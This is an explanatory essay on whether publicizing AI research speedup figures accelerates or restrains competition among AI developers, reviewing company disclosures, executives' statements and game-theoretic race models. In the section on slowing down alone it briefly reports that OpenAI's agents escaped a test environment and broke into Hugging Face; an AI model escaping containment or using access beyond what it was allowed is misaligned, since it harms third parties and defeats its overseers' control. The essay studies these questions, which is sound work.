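# Does Publicizing AI Research Speedups Fuel or Dampen Racing?

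## What is disclosed about AI research speedups, and why it is disputed

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. "AI research speedup", or AI research acceleration, means how much faster AI research goes because AI systems do part of the work. In 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, published detailed internal figures on this speedup.

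People disagree about the effects of publishing such figures. Some expect more racing, in which developers move faster or spend less on safety than they would if their rivals weren't doing the same. Others expect that rivals who can see each other's pace will find it easier to hold back together, that governments will be less likely to overreact, and that the public will have grounds to demand caution.

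### How AI systems take part in AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of staff who do most of the work at a frontier developer. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, watch the run for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power.

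AI systems entered AI research through engineering work. The report grew out of a closed workshop in July 2025. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

By 2026 the tools had taken on larger pieces of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, describes engineers who give its model Claude a loosely specified problem and let it choose the method. Claude is much weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step, and a separate Claude that could see how the session ended judged the suggestions. The judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's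 choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents produce, and that people still set the priorities.

Recursive self-improvement would mean AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic writes that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

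### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. The figure measures the quantity of code, so it does not show that Anthropic's research goes eight times faster.

Another reason is structural. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that stay slow limit the overall pace. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instant would only cut the total time in half. At Anthropic, the slow part turned out to be human review of the new code. OpenAI names computing power as another limit, because each additional experiment needs chips.

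Anthropic claims that its Mythos Preview model made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates how much this would speed up AI progress if it meant that every employee worked at four times normal speed. The post's author models research progress as L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the speed of labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C does not change, research progresses 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But the author estimates that better algorithms account for only two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast.

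The author is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would change the result to about 1.3 or 2.1. The author also doubts the fourfold premise and guesses, with low confidence, that labour really speeds up by a factor of 1.55. Under the same formula, that would speed up AI progress by less than a fifth.

A speedup need not feed on itself either. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress accelerates on its own if, with staff and computing power held constant, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes the discovery of further improvements more than 1% faster. If the effect is smaller, growth fades. They roughly estimate the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability. They estimate the actual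 gain since the arrival of coding agents at around 9%, and they think it has been rising. Both numbers are very uncertain.

A published speedup leaves a lot open to interpretation, so the same figure may alarm some readers and not others. Toner and colleagues found that people at the 2025 workshop who expected an explosion of capabilities and those who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence.

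### Levels, rates and intentions

A developer can disclose three things: what a model can do, how much faster research is going, and whether the developer would slow down.

Capability levels are the easiest to check, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. But developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders learn of a new level late. The monitoring lag is the time between a developer's internal progress and when rivals can observe it.

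Only people inside AI companies can see how much AI is speeding up their research, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Developers publish proxies, such as the share of code that AI writes or the results of staff surveys. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

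*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the point at which small improvements begin to compound from one generation of models to the next. That point depends on how strong the feedback is compared with how quickly further progress gets harder, and it need not coincide with any particular level of ability. In the model, a developer can pass this point before any acceleration shows, and can also progress rapidly without ever passing it.

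Intentions are the hardest to verify. Anthropic has described a conditional slowdown, writing that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Rivals can judge such a statement only by conduct, which can mislead. In August 2026 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%. Increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of that drop. An outsider who tracked only Astra would have reported a sharp slowdown, although the total across the workloads OpenAI analysed barely changed.

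### Who sees the figures

In this context, transparency means sharing information about AI research progress with someone outside the developer. There are at least six possible recipients, and they can use the information in very different ways.

When companies publish their AI research speedups, the public can use the information to press for rules. OpenAI says it publishes mainly because people need to understand where frontier AI is heading to have a say in it. Rival firms can respond by copying, speeding up their own work, or publishing their own figures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect leading companies to report gains in computing efficiency readily, as advertising, and lagging companies to hesitate.

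Toner and colleagues note that companies have some incentive to share information selectively to attract money from investors. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that valuations depend on investors believing in a technical edge. Anthropic, worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when it released its June figures (Fortune, 2026).

The developer's own government can regulate, subsidise or commandeer it. Foreign governments can respond by starting their own programmes or by spying. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States consider collecting intelligence on research automation at foreign companies, and other states may have had the same idea. Foreign-policy readers do pay attention to these disclosures. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the June essay as a report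 on "the pace of the AI race".

Independent evaluators can check whether the figures are true. Some would be embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access inside a company. Anthropic plans to admit several.

### How publicity could speed up a race

The argument that publicity fuels racing needs four things to hold in turn.

1. Rivals and funders learn something new from the figure. They may not. Competitors measure their own speedups and hire each other's staff, and investors may write the number off as marketing. If forecasts, valuations and rivals' plans look the same after publication as before, the argument stops here.
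2. They conclude that the prize is near and that they can still win it. A trailing firm that reads the figure, decides the leader is out of reach and turns to other products would be evidence against this. So would a firm that comes away more frightened than tempted.
3. They add effort, in the form of money, chips or researchers. A firm that already uses every chip it can get has little to add, and a spending plan that predates the figure owes nothing to it.
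4. They pay for some of the extra speed with safety work, by shortening tests or by moving people and computing power elsewhere. Safety budgets and testing periods that hold steady while development accelerates would tell against this step.

If all of this happens, the developer that published first sees its rivals gaining and has a reason to hurry in turn.

### How publicity could slow one down

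The opposing argument begins with two conditions.

1. The figure lets outsiders see a developer's real pace soon enough to matter. Anthropic itself concedes that companies lack a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This condition fails if an audit finds the true pace far from the published one, or if the monitoring lag is long enough for a rival to build a decisive lead unseen.
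2. Rivals publish too, and their progress becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A firm that will slow down only if others do needs this, because it has to trust that the others can see it slowing. One-sided publication, with competitors staying silent, would count as a failure.

When both conditions hold, rivals have mutual visibility, meaning each can see the others' research progress soon after it happens. This could bring three benefits, any of which could appear without the others.

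- Rivals can check promises. This would look wrong if a developer broke its word and the figures did not show it, or if everyone could see the others slowing down and carried on regardless.
- Governments can correct false alarms. An official who fears a sudden leap sees a modest number and holds off. Drastic measures in response to unremarkable figures would be evidence to the contrary.
- The public can put pressure on companies and lawmakers. Here the test is whether opinion moves after publication, and whether anyone in power responds when it does.

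### Why the choice of audience can change the answer

Both arguments can be right about the same blog post, because investors may respond to it by putting in a lot of money while voters respond by asking for a law.

If a developer instead shows its figures only to its own government, rivals and funders learn nothing, so the argument that disclosure fuels racing does not apply. Most of the argument that disclosure dampens racing does not apply either, because competitors cannot check promises against numbers they have not seen, and voters have no figures to cite. That government might still avoid a false alarm, but a foreign government that sees a company and its state sharing secrets might well assume the worst.

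Chan and colleagues raise a middle option, in which companies report confidentially and the government holds industry-wide totals. If officials then published a total, everyone would see the general pace but not who was ahead. A total cannot, however, show whether any one company kept its word.

A developer cannot publish a figure for voters alone, because any published figure reaches all six audiences at once, including the ones the developer would rather avoid.

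### What changed in 2026

In a January 2026 workshop report, Toner and colleagues described the available evidence as patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies chose to release. They wrote that the prospect of automated AI research was almost unheard of in many circles outside the industry.

AI companies soon published more figures. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had committed to publishing more detail on how AI had sped up its work, and the June essay followed. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI released its own data on 6 September, partly to encourage other companies to do the same. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic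 introduced an index on 17 September of how much of its research Claude performs, one of a set of measures it plans to update regularly.

The companies published this evidence around the time their leaders were calling for a slowdown. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI released its data at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In the days before Anthropic's index appeared, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25%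 of its research and development*. Pacing here means deliberately holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match.

Anthropic's June essay contains both the eightfold figure and the offer to pause if others verifiably do. A competitor could cite it as a reason to hurry, and a regulator as a reason to make everyone slow down.

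## What developers, safety researchers and security writers have argued since 2023

Few people who have argued about the AI race since 2023 have directly addressed research speedup figures. They have mostly argued about whether to slow down and whether to work in the open. Their positions still bear on whether to publicize speedups, because each assumes that rivals, officials or voters will respond in a certain way to what they can see. These assumptions are not evidence of transparency's effects.

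### Whether it helps to slow down alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training, and not to deploy, any AI system for which it could not guarantee proper safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he was talking about stopping while competitors continued. The new policy instead commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

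Kaplan treats rivals' speed as fixed. If they hurry partly because Anthropic is close to them, a pause would ease some of the pressure. He also leaves out the danger that a company's own next model might pose, which a pause would delay regardless of what rivals did.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave more weight to that danger in September 2026. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In an essay for OpenAI, he wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Ten months earlier, OpenAI had only asked whether the whole field should slow down. Between the two statements, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a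 platform for sharing AI models. But "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when that is, and outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping its word unless they can see how fast it is going.

Two other heads of AI companies discussed slowing down at Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of people, was five to ten years away. He said a slightly slower pace than that might be good, to give society time to adapt, but would require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AGI could take as little as one or two years, and said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline.

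The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China, which he said would leave a competition between himself and Hassabis that he was "very confident that we can work out".

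This answer assumes that companies can trust each other in a way that states can't, and that an understanding between two chief executives would hold for OpenAI, xAI and Meta, which were not represented on stage. A published speedup figure reaches both American companies and China. If Amodei is right, it is useful for the American companies to see each other's progress, but showing it to China gains little because no agreement could follow.

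When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't exploit it. The Decoder reported that Kaplan and Amodei both signed an employees' statement that makes a similar point about companies and countries.

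Martin also gives three reasons for the change in mood: the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic report about users who tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building bioweapons, and the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience with AI. He does not list speedup figures, though they may have contributed to the cumulative effect.

### Whether racing makes rivals race

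In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against people who want their country to build AGI first. These people typically believe that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. The two philosophers present a payoff table showing how an advocate of racing sees the choice, then revise it twice in response to their own objections. The numbers below are one side's payoffs.

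| Outcome | Advocates' view | After counting the added risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only we race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advocates see this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both sides therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

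Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a race between both sides from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of haste. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. There is also less time to pass laws and negotiate, and a greater risk of war.

The second change lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country that is only slightly behind may be hard to dominate. It could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The authors therefore conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

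That is true, but only barely. In the last column, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so someone who takes the rival's behaviour as given would have no reason to hold back.

So the case against racing depends on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible. They add that a country that holds back can still discourage its rival from racing through cooperation or deterrence, such as the threat of sabotage.

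The payoffs in the last column give a sense of how strong this influence has to be. Suppose the rival races with probability q if we hold back and with probability r if we race. Then:

- holding back is worth 3(1 − q), or 3 − 3q;
- racing is worth 3(1 − r) + r, or 3 − 2r.

Holding back is better only if r, the chance that the rival races if we race, is more than one and a half times q, the chance that it races even if we hold back. If q is 20%, for example, r must be above 30%. If q is more than two thirds, holding back can't be better, because r would have to exceed 100%. The authors warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so the factor of one and a half is only an illustration. But with any numbers in the same order, the choice depends on how much one side's conduct changes the other's.

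A rival can only respond to conduct it knows about. A published speedup could raise r by persuading a rival that the race is on and that it is falling behind. This is the argument's strongest reason for keeping speedups quiet. But it depends on a rival staying calm when it sees nothing, when it might instead assume the worst. A rival also can't see restraint that is kept secret, so the country holding back loses the benefit of a low q.

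Some of the same authors apply the argument to claims that a race is under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that China does not obviously speak or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They follow the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States. They argue that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

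If that is correct, American statements could do harm even when nobody speeds up. But this requires Chinese leaders to base their decisions on what Americans say about AI, when they can also watch American products, budgets and export controls. Rendall and colleagues themselves point out that Washington loosened its chip controls, which doesn't look like consistent racing. They add that much of the lobbying for competitive policies comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies have this kind of privileged information about their own research speedups.

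### Whether secrecy is a symptom or a cause

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race rewards secrecy, because developers want to stop competitors from copying important research ideas. This secrecy hinders public deliberation, which is already slow. Rendall and colleagues make the same claim, but they cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum for it, along with a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so their paper should not count as independent support.

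The claim that racing causes secrecy doesn't imply that openness would reduce racing. The secrecy in question also covers research ideas, which a speedup figure doesn't reveal. A rival who reads that Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code learns nothing about how to do the same. A company can therefore race hard while keeping its methods secret and publicizing its speedups.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that secrecy is itself dangerous. He wrote in 2025 that if a company built AGI in secret, very few people would be able to notice it going wrong, and those few would hold enormous power. In 2024, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, and that they publish the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe. They also wanted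 the law to protect whistleblowers.

Kokotajlo's argument is about undetected errors and the abuse of power, so it could hold even if openness made racing somewhat worse. One would then have to weigh the added racing against those risks. The argument assumes that outsiders who see a problem can make the company act on it.

OpenAI's position on sharing is narrower than Axios suggested. The December 2025 post that Axios paraphrased is probably *Hello World*, which opened OpenAI's alignment research blog. In it, OpenAI wrote that it studies how to develop self-improving AI safely and wants to share more of that work with other researchers, earlier. It did not claim that withholding information is what makes self-improvement dangerous, or promise to publish how fast its research was going.

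A month earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had called on frontier laboratories to share safety research, what they learn about new risks, and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". OpenAI expected that rapid progress towards superintelligence would require close work with the executive branch and with agencies of several countries, including on self-improving AI. For AI at roughly today's level, it wanted most developers to face minimal additional regulation.

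Safety methods are easier to share than progress figures, because a rival's accident hurts everyone. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices made Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful. A rival can use a speedup figure to judge how far ahead the other side might be, and writers disagree about whether that calms or alarms the rival.

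### Whether informed officials choose caution

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the June 2026 essay as a way to warn the public. He told Axios that Anthropic had always found it best to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what is coming. The company wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest.

Clark doesn't explain why better-informed lawmakers would be more careful, when they might instead decide to subsidise the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several official responses of that kind. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The 2025 American AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. A 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly influential in Washington, had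 warned that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage. All of this came before the companies published detailed speedup figures, so the figures can't have caused it. But it shows that officials can take the prospect of powerful AI seriously and still choose to speed up its development.

Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and international security for CFR, responded to Anthropic's essay as Clark presumably hoped, saying that the risks should serve as a wake-up call to the public. He thought a collective effort at arms control was worth attempting but was pessimistic about its chances. Anthropic had conceded that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever defects while others pause could take the lead. Goldstein also named China as an obstacle, which Anthropic had not done. In his view, Beijing is interested in safeguards largely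 because they would reduce the American advantage.

Goldstein's article also shows how a warning can become more extreme as it is repeated. He expects self-improving AI to compress the innovation timeline from months to "literally seconds". At Davos, Amodei had said that AI may be unable to speed up some parts of the self-improvement loop, including chips, chip manufacturing and model training time. A reader who knows only Goldstein's version would have stronger grounds for panic, or for a crash programme, than one who also knows Amodei's.

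Other readers see no cause for alarm. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that large language models will never reach humanlike intelligence. On that view, faster research on language models does not bring humanlike intelligence any closer.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies that issue them

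Before the June essay appeared, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda". Nolan explains this as the charge that Anthropic talks about responsible development in order to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge. After the essay appeared, some observers wondered whether the talk of self-improving AI was meant to excite investors, since Anthropic was about to go public.

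These two suspicions predict opposite effects. If the essay works as hype, investors put in more money and development speeds up. If it works as regulatory capture, new rules hold back competitors and the field slows down, although an incumbent keeps its lead. Neither effect depends on the motive, because a sincere warning can also attract investors or lead to rules that favour large companies.

Whether rules would protect incumbents depends on who has to follow them. Requiring every developer to have a licence would most burden small companies with few lawyers. The pause Anthropic described in June would apply only to well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, including Anthropic. It could still protect the leader, because the laboratories would stop with the existing gaps between them in place.

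Other critics object to restraint itself. In a 2023 essay that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called a Chinese victory in AI the technology's single greatest risk. This assumes that China is trying to win an AI race and that American caution would let it. Others expect AI to cure diseases and raise living standards, so they see every year of delay as harmful. Some also argue that speed helps safety because researchers can learn to align powerful systems only by working on and with them. OpenAI gives a version of this argument as one reason for automating research.

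People who accept these arguments can agree with safety researchers that publishing speedups makes rivals hurry, but see that as a reason to publish. For them, the harm would come if the public became frightened enough to demand a halt.

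## Models in which knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table leaves out what each side knows about the other. An older mathematical model includes this. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared AI races in which teams know nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's, and concluded that the danger rises as teams know more. The model appeared in a journal in 2016, and later work that disputes its conclusion builds on it.

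### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. This capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, where c is its capability and s is its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, however small its margin. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

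A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The maximum µ determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by giving up little more than a tenth of the safety scale. If µ is 5, the weakest team can't beat the strongest even if it takes no precautions.

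### Why a close follower makes the leader careless

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety level s. The follower can then do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake. For that it needs a safety level just below s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D.

The follower is indifferent between overtaking and letting the leader win when s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e. If the leader is safer than that, the follower gains by overtaking. If the leader is less safe, it takes extra risk when it would have won anyway. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result.

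If enmity is 0.6 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, its safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With a lead of 0.06, its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.6 or more, it can be completely safe. The follower never overtakes in any of these cases, but when the lead is below 0.6, the leader cuts corners because the follower could overtake.

Lower enmity, like a longer lead, increases the leader's safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied a pledge by which the winner donates part of an enormous profit to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and both teams value the donation as much as winning, the effective enmity in this example falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This doubles the leader's safety at a lead of 0.06 and makes it complete at a lead of 0.3.

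### Average risk under the three conditions

To compare the three conditions, one has to average over all the capabilities that chance might hand out.

When neither team knows either team's capability, the two have no reason to behave differently, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth e × s, so the team gains e × s × ε/µ. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(2e). If µ/(2e) exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety.

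When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win, so they can be careful, while weak teams take risks. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
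| 0.6 | 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

General ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team has no special reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is weak, or to hurry if it doesn't know the race is close. But AI companies test their own models, so they can't return to that condition. The relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns. The paper's headline conclusion is too strong there, because at an enmity of 0.6, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until µ reaches about 1.62.

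Under private knowledge, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. Under public knowledge, it takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two. Armstrong and colleagues accept this in the body of the paper, where they suggest encouraging teams to share information when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher.

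Public knowledge is more dangerous when there are more competitors, because the top two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams alone. At an enmity of 0.6 and µ = 2, the risk rises from 27% with two teams to 51% with five.

### Close races and distant races

An average conceals how much the effect of disclosure depends on the gap. Take a leader with a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.6. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, whoever is behind it. Now let both teams see both capabilities:

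| Follower's capability | Lead | Risk before disclosure | Risk after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.06 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 50% | 0% |

Disclosure nearly doubles the risk in a close race but removes it in a distant one. At this level of enmity, a race is close if the lead is less than three eighths of the leader's capability.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety to win. They cite the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as an example of a close race. It led the United States to prioritise its delayed satellite programme, and the country launched its own satellite four months later. Their example of a distant race is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation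 Treaty, under which most states accept that they are far behind the nuclear powers and forgo weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

These cases illustrate the distinction more than they test it. The authors chose them to fit, and the cases mostly show how fast states built things, which is only loosely connected to how many precautions those states skipped.

### How much a small lead decides

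Many of the alarming numbers above come from the rule that the higher score always wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, calls this a cliff. A follower just short of the leader's score can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a little safety. The gain is so much larger than the sacrifice that somebody always finds the trade worthwhile.

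The post replaces the cliff with a slope, on which a little more effort makes victory a little more likely. A developer should then move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe result) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

Suppose a cut lowers the chance of a safe result by 10% and raises the chance of winning by 5%. The ratio is 2, and the loss on the right-hand side is below 1 if a rival's victory is worth anything, so the cut is a mistake. If the same cut raises the chance of winning by 20%, the ratio is 0.5, and the cut is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than half the value by losing the race. The ratio falls further on the cliff, where it is practically zero.

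A commenter on the post argues that such cliffs mostly don't exist, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. The commenter concludes that it probably does no harm for teams to know more about each other. The value of coming second is a matter of enmity, though, and would reduce the danger even if the cliff were real.

Emery-Xu and colleagues measure how steep the slope is with a number m, which they call decisiveness. Between two states, the one whose score is higher by L wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

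When rivals are exactly tied, cutting safety by ε raises a rival's chance of winning by mε/4, and winning is still worth e × s more than losing. The expected loss from the lower safety is again ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at s = 2/(me). With an enmity of 0.6, tied rivals who know they are tied therefore stay completely safe as long as m is below about 3.3. Their safety is 0.56 at m = 6 and 0.17 at m = 20, compared with zero in Armstrong's model.

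In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues work through, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. At low decisiveness, cutting corners gains rivals little, so those who can see each other's progress soon stop. Those who can't see it stop more slowly, because each may still fear that it is behind.

According to the authors, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. But m = 6 isn't very extreme. A state with a lead of 0.1 still loses about a third of the time, so knowledge of a rival's progress can do harm even when a small lead is far from guaranteeing a win. The harm also isn't greatest when any lead guarantees a win. Armstrong's formulas cover that case, and with the same enmity and µ they give a risk of about 49% under both private and public knowledge.

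Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low where researchers are still searching a wide space of ideas, and high where a technology is an iteration of an existing one. If AI progress comes mainly from training known kinds of model with more chips, a small lead is likely to matter more than if progress depends on an unpredictable discovery. In a summary of an earlier version of their paper, they point out that leading AI laboratories publish results on capabilities and still invest heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong's model predicts. This is weak evidence against the model, because a laboratory can spend a lot on safety and still spend much less than it would without rivals.

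They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions also affect the risk, each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and safety falls under all three information conditions. This seems closer to AI, where companies that are behind also release models.

### Whether a distant follower stays calm

In Armstrong's model, a follower that is far enough behind has no reason to gamble. In other models, this depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related result by Stafford's group, in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

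In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues let states choose only between pausing and racing, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong, they allow a catastrophe to be worse than any defeat. When the rivals are nearly level, both race unless they fear a catastrophe enough. When the gap is wide, in some cases the leader pauses out of caution and the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake a careful leader. Players who fell behind were also more reckless in a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

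The missile race of the 1950s does not fit the calming effect well. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership exaggerated its arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated privately that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

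The paper treats this as a case of private information, since the Soviet Union never backed up its claims, and suggests that credible figures might have prevented the race. True figures would have helped by showing that there was no Soviet lead. But the Americans believed they were far behind, and that belief didn't calm them. The simpler reading is that a large gap is frightening when the rival is an enemy.

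### What the models leave out

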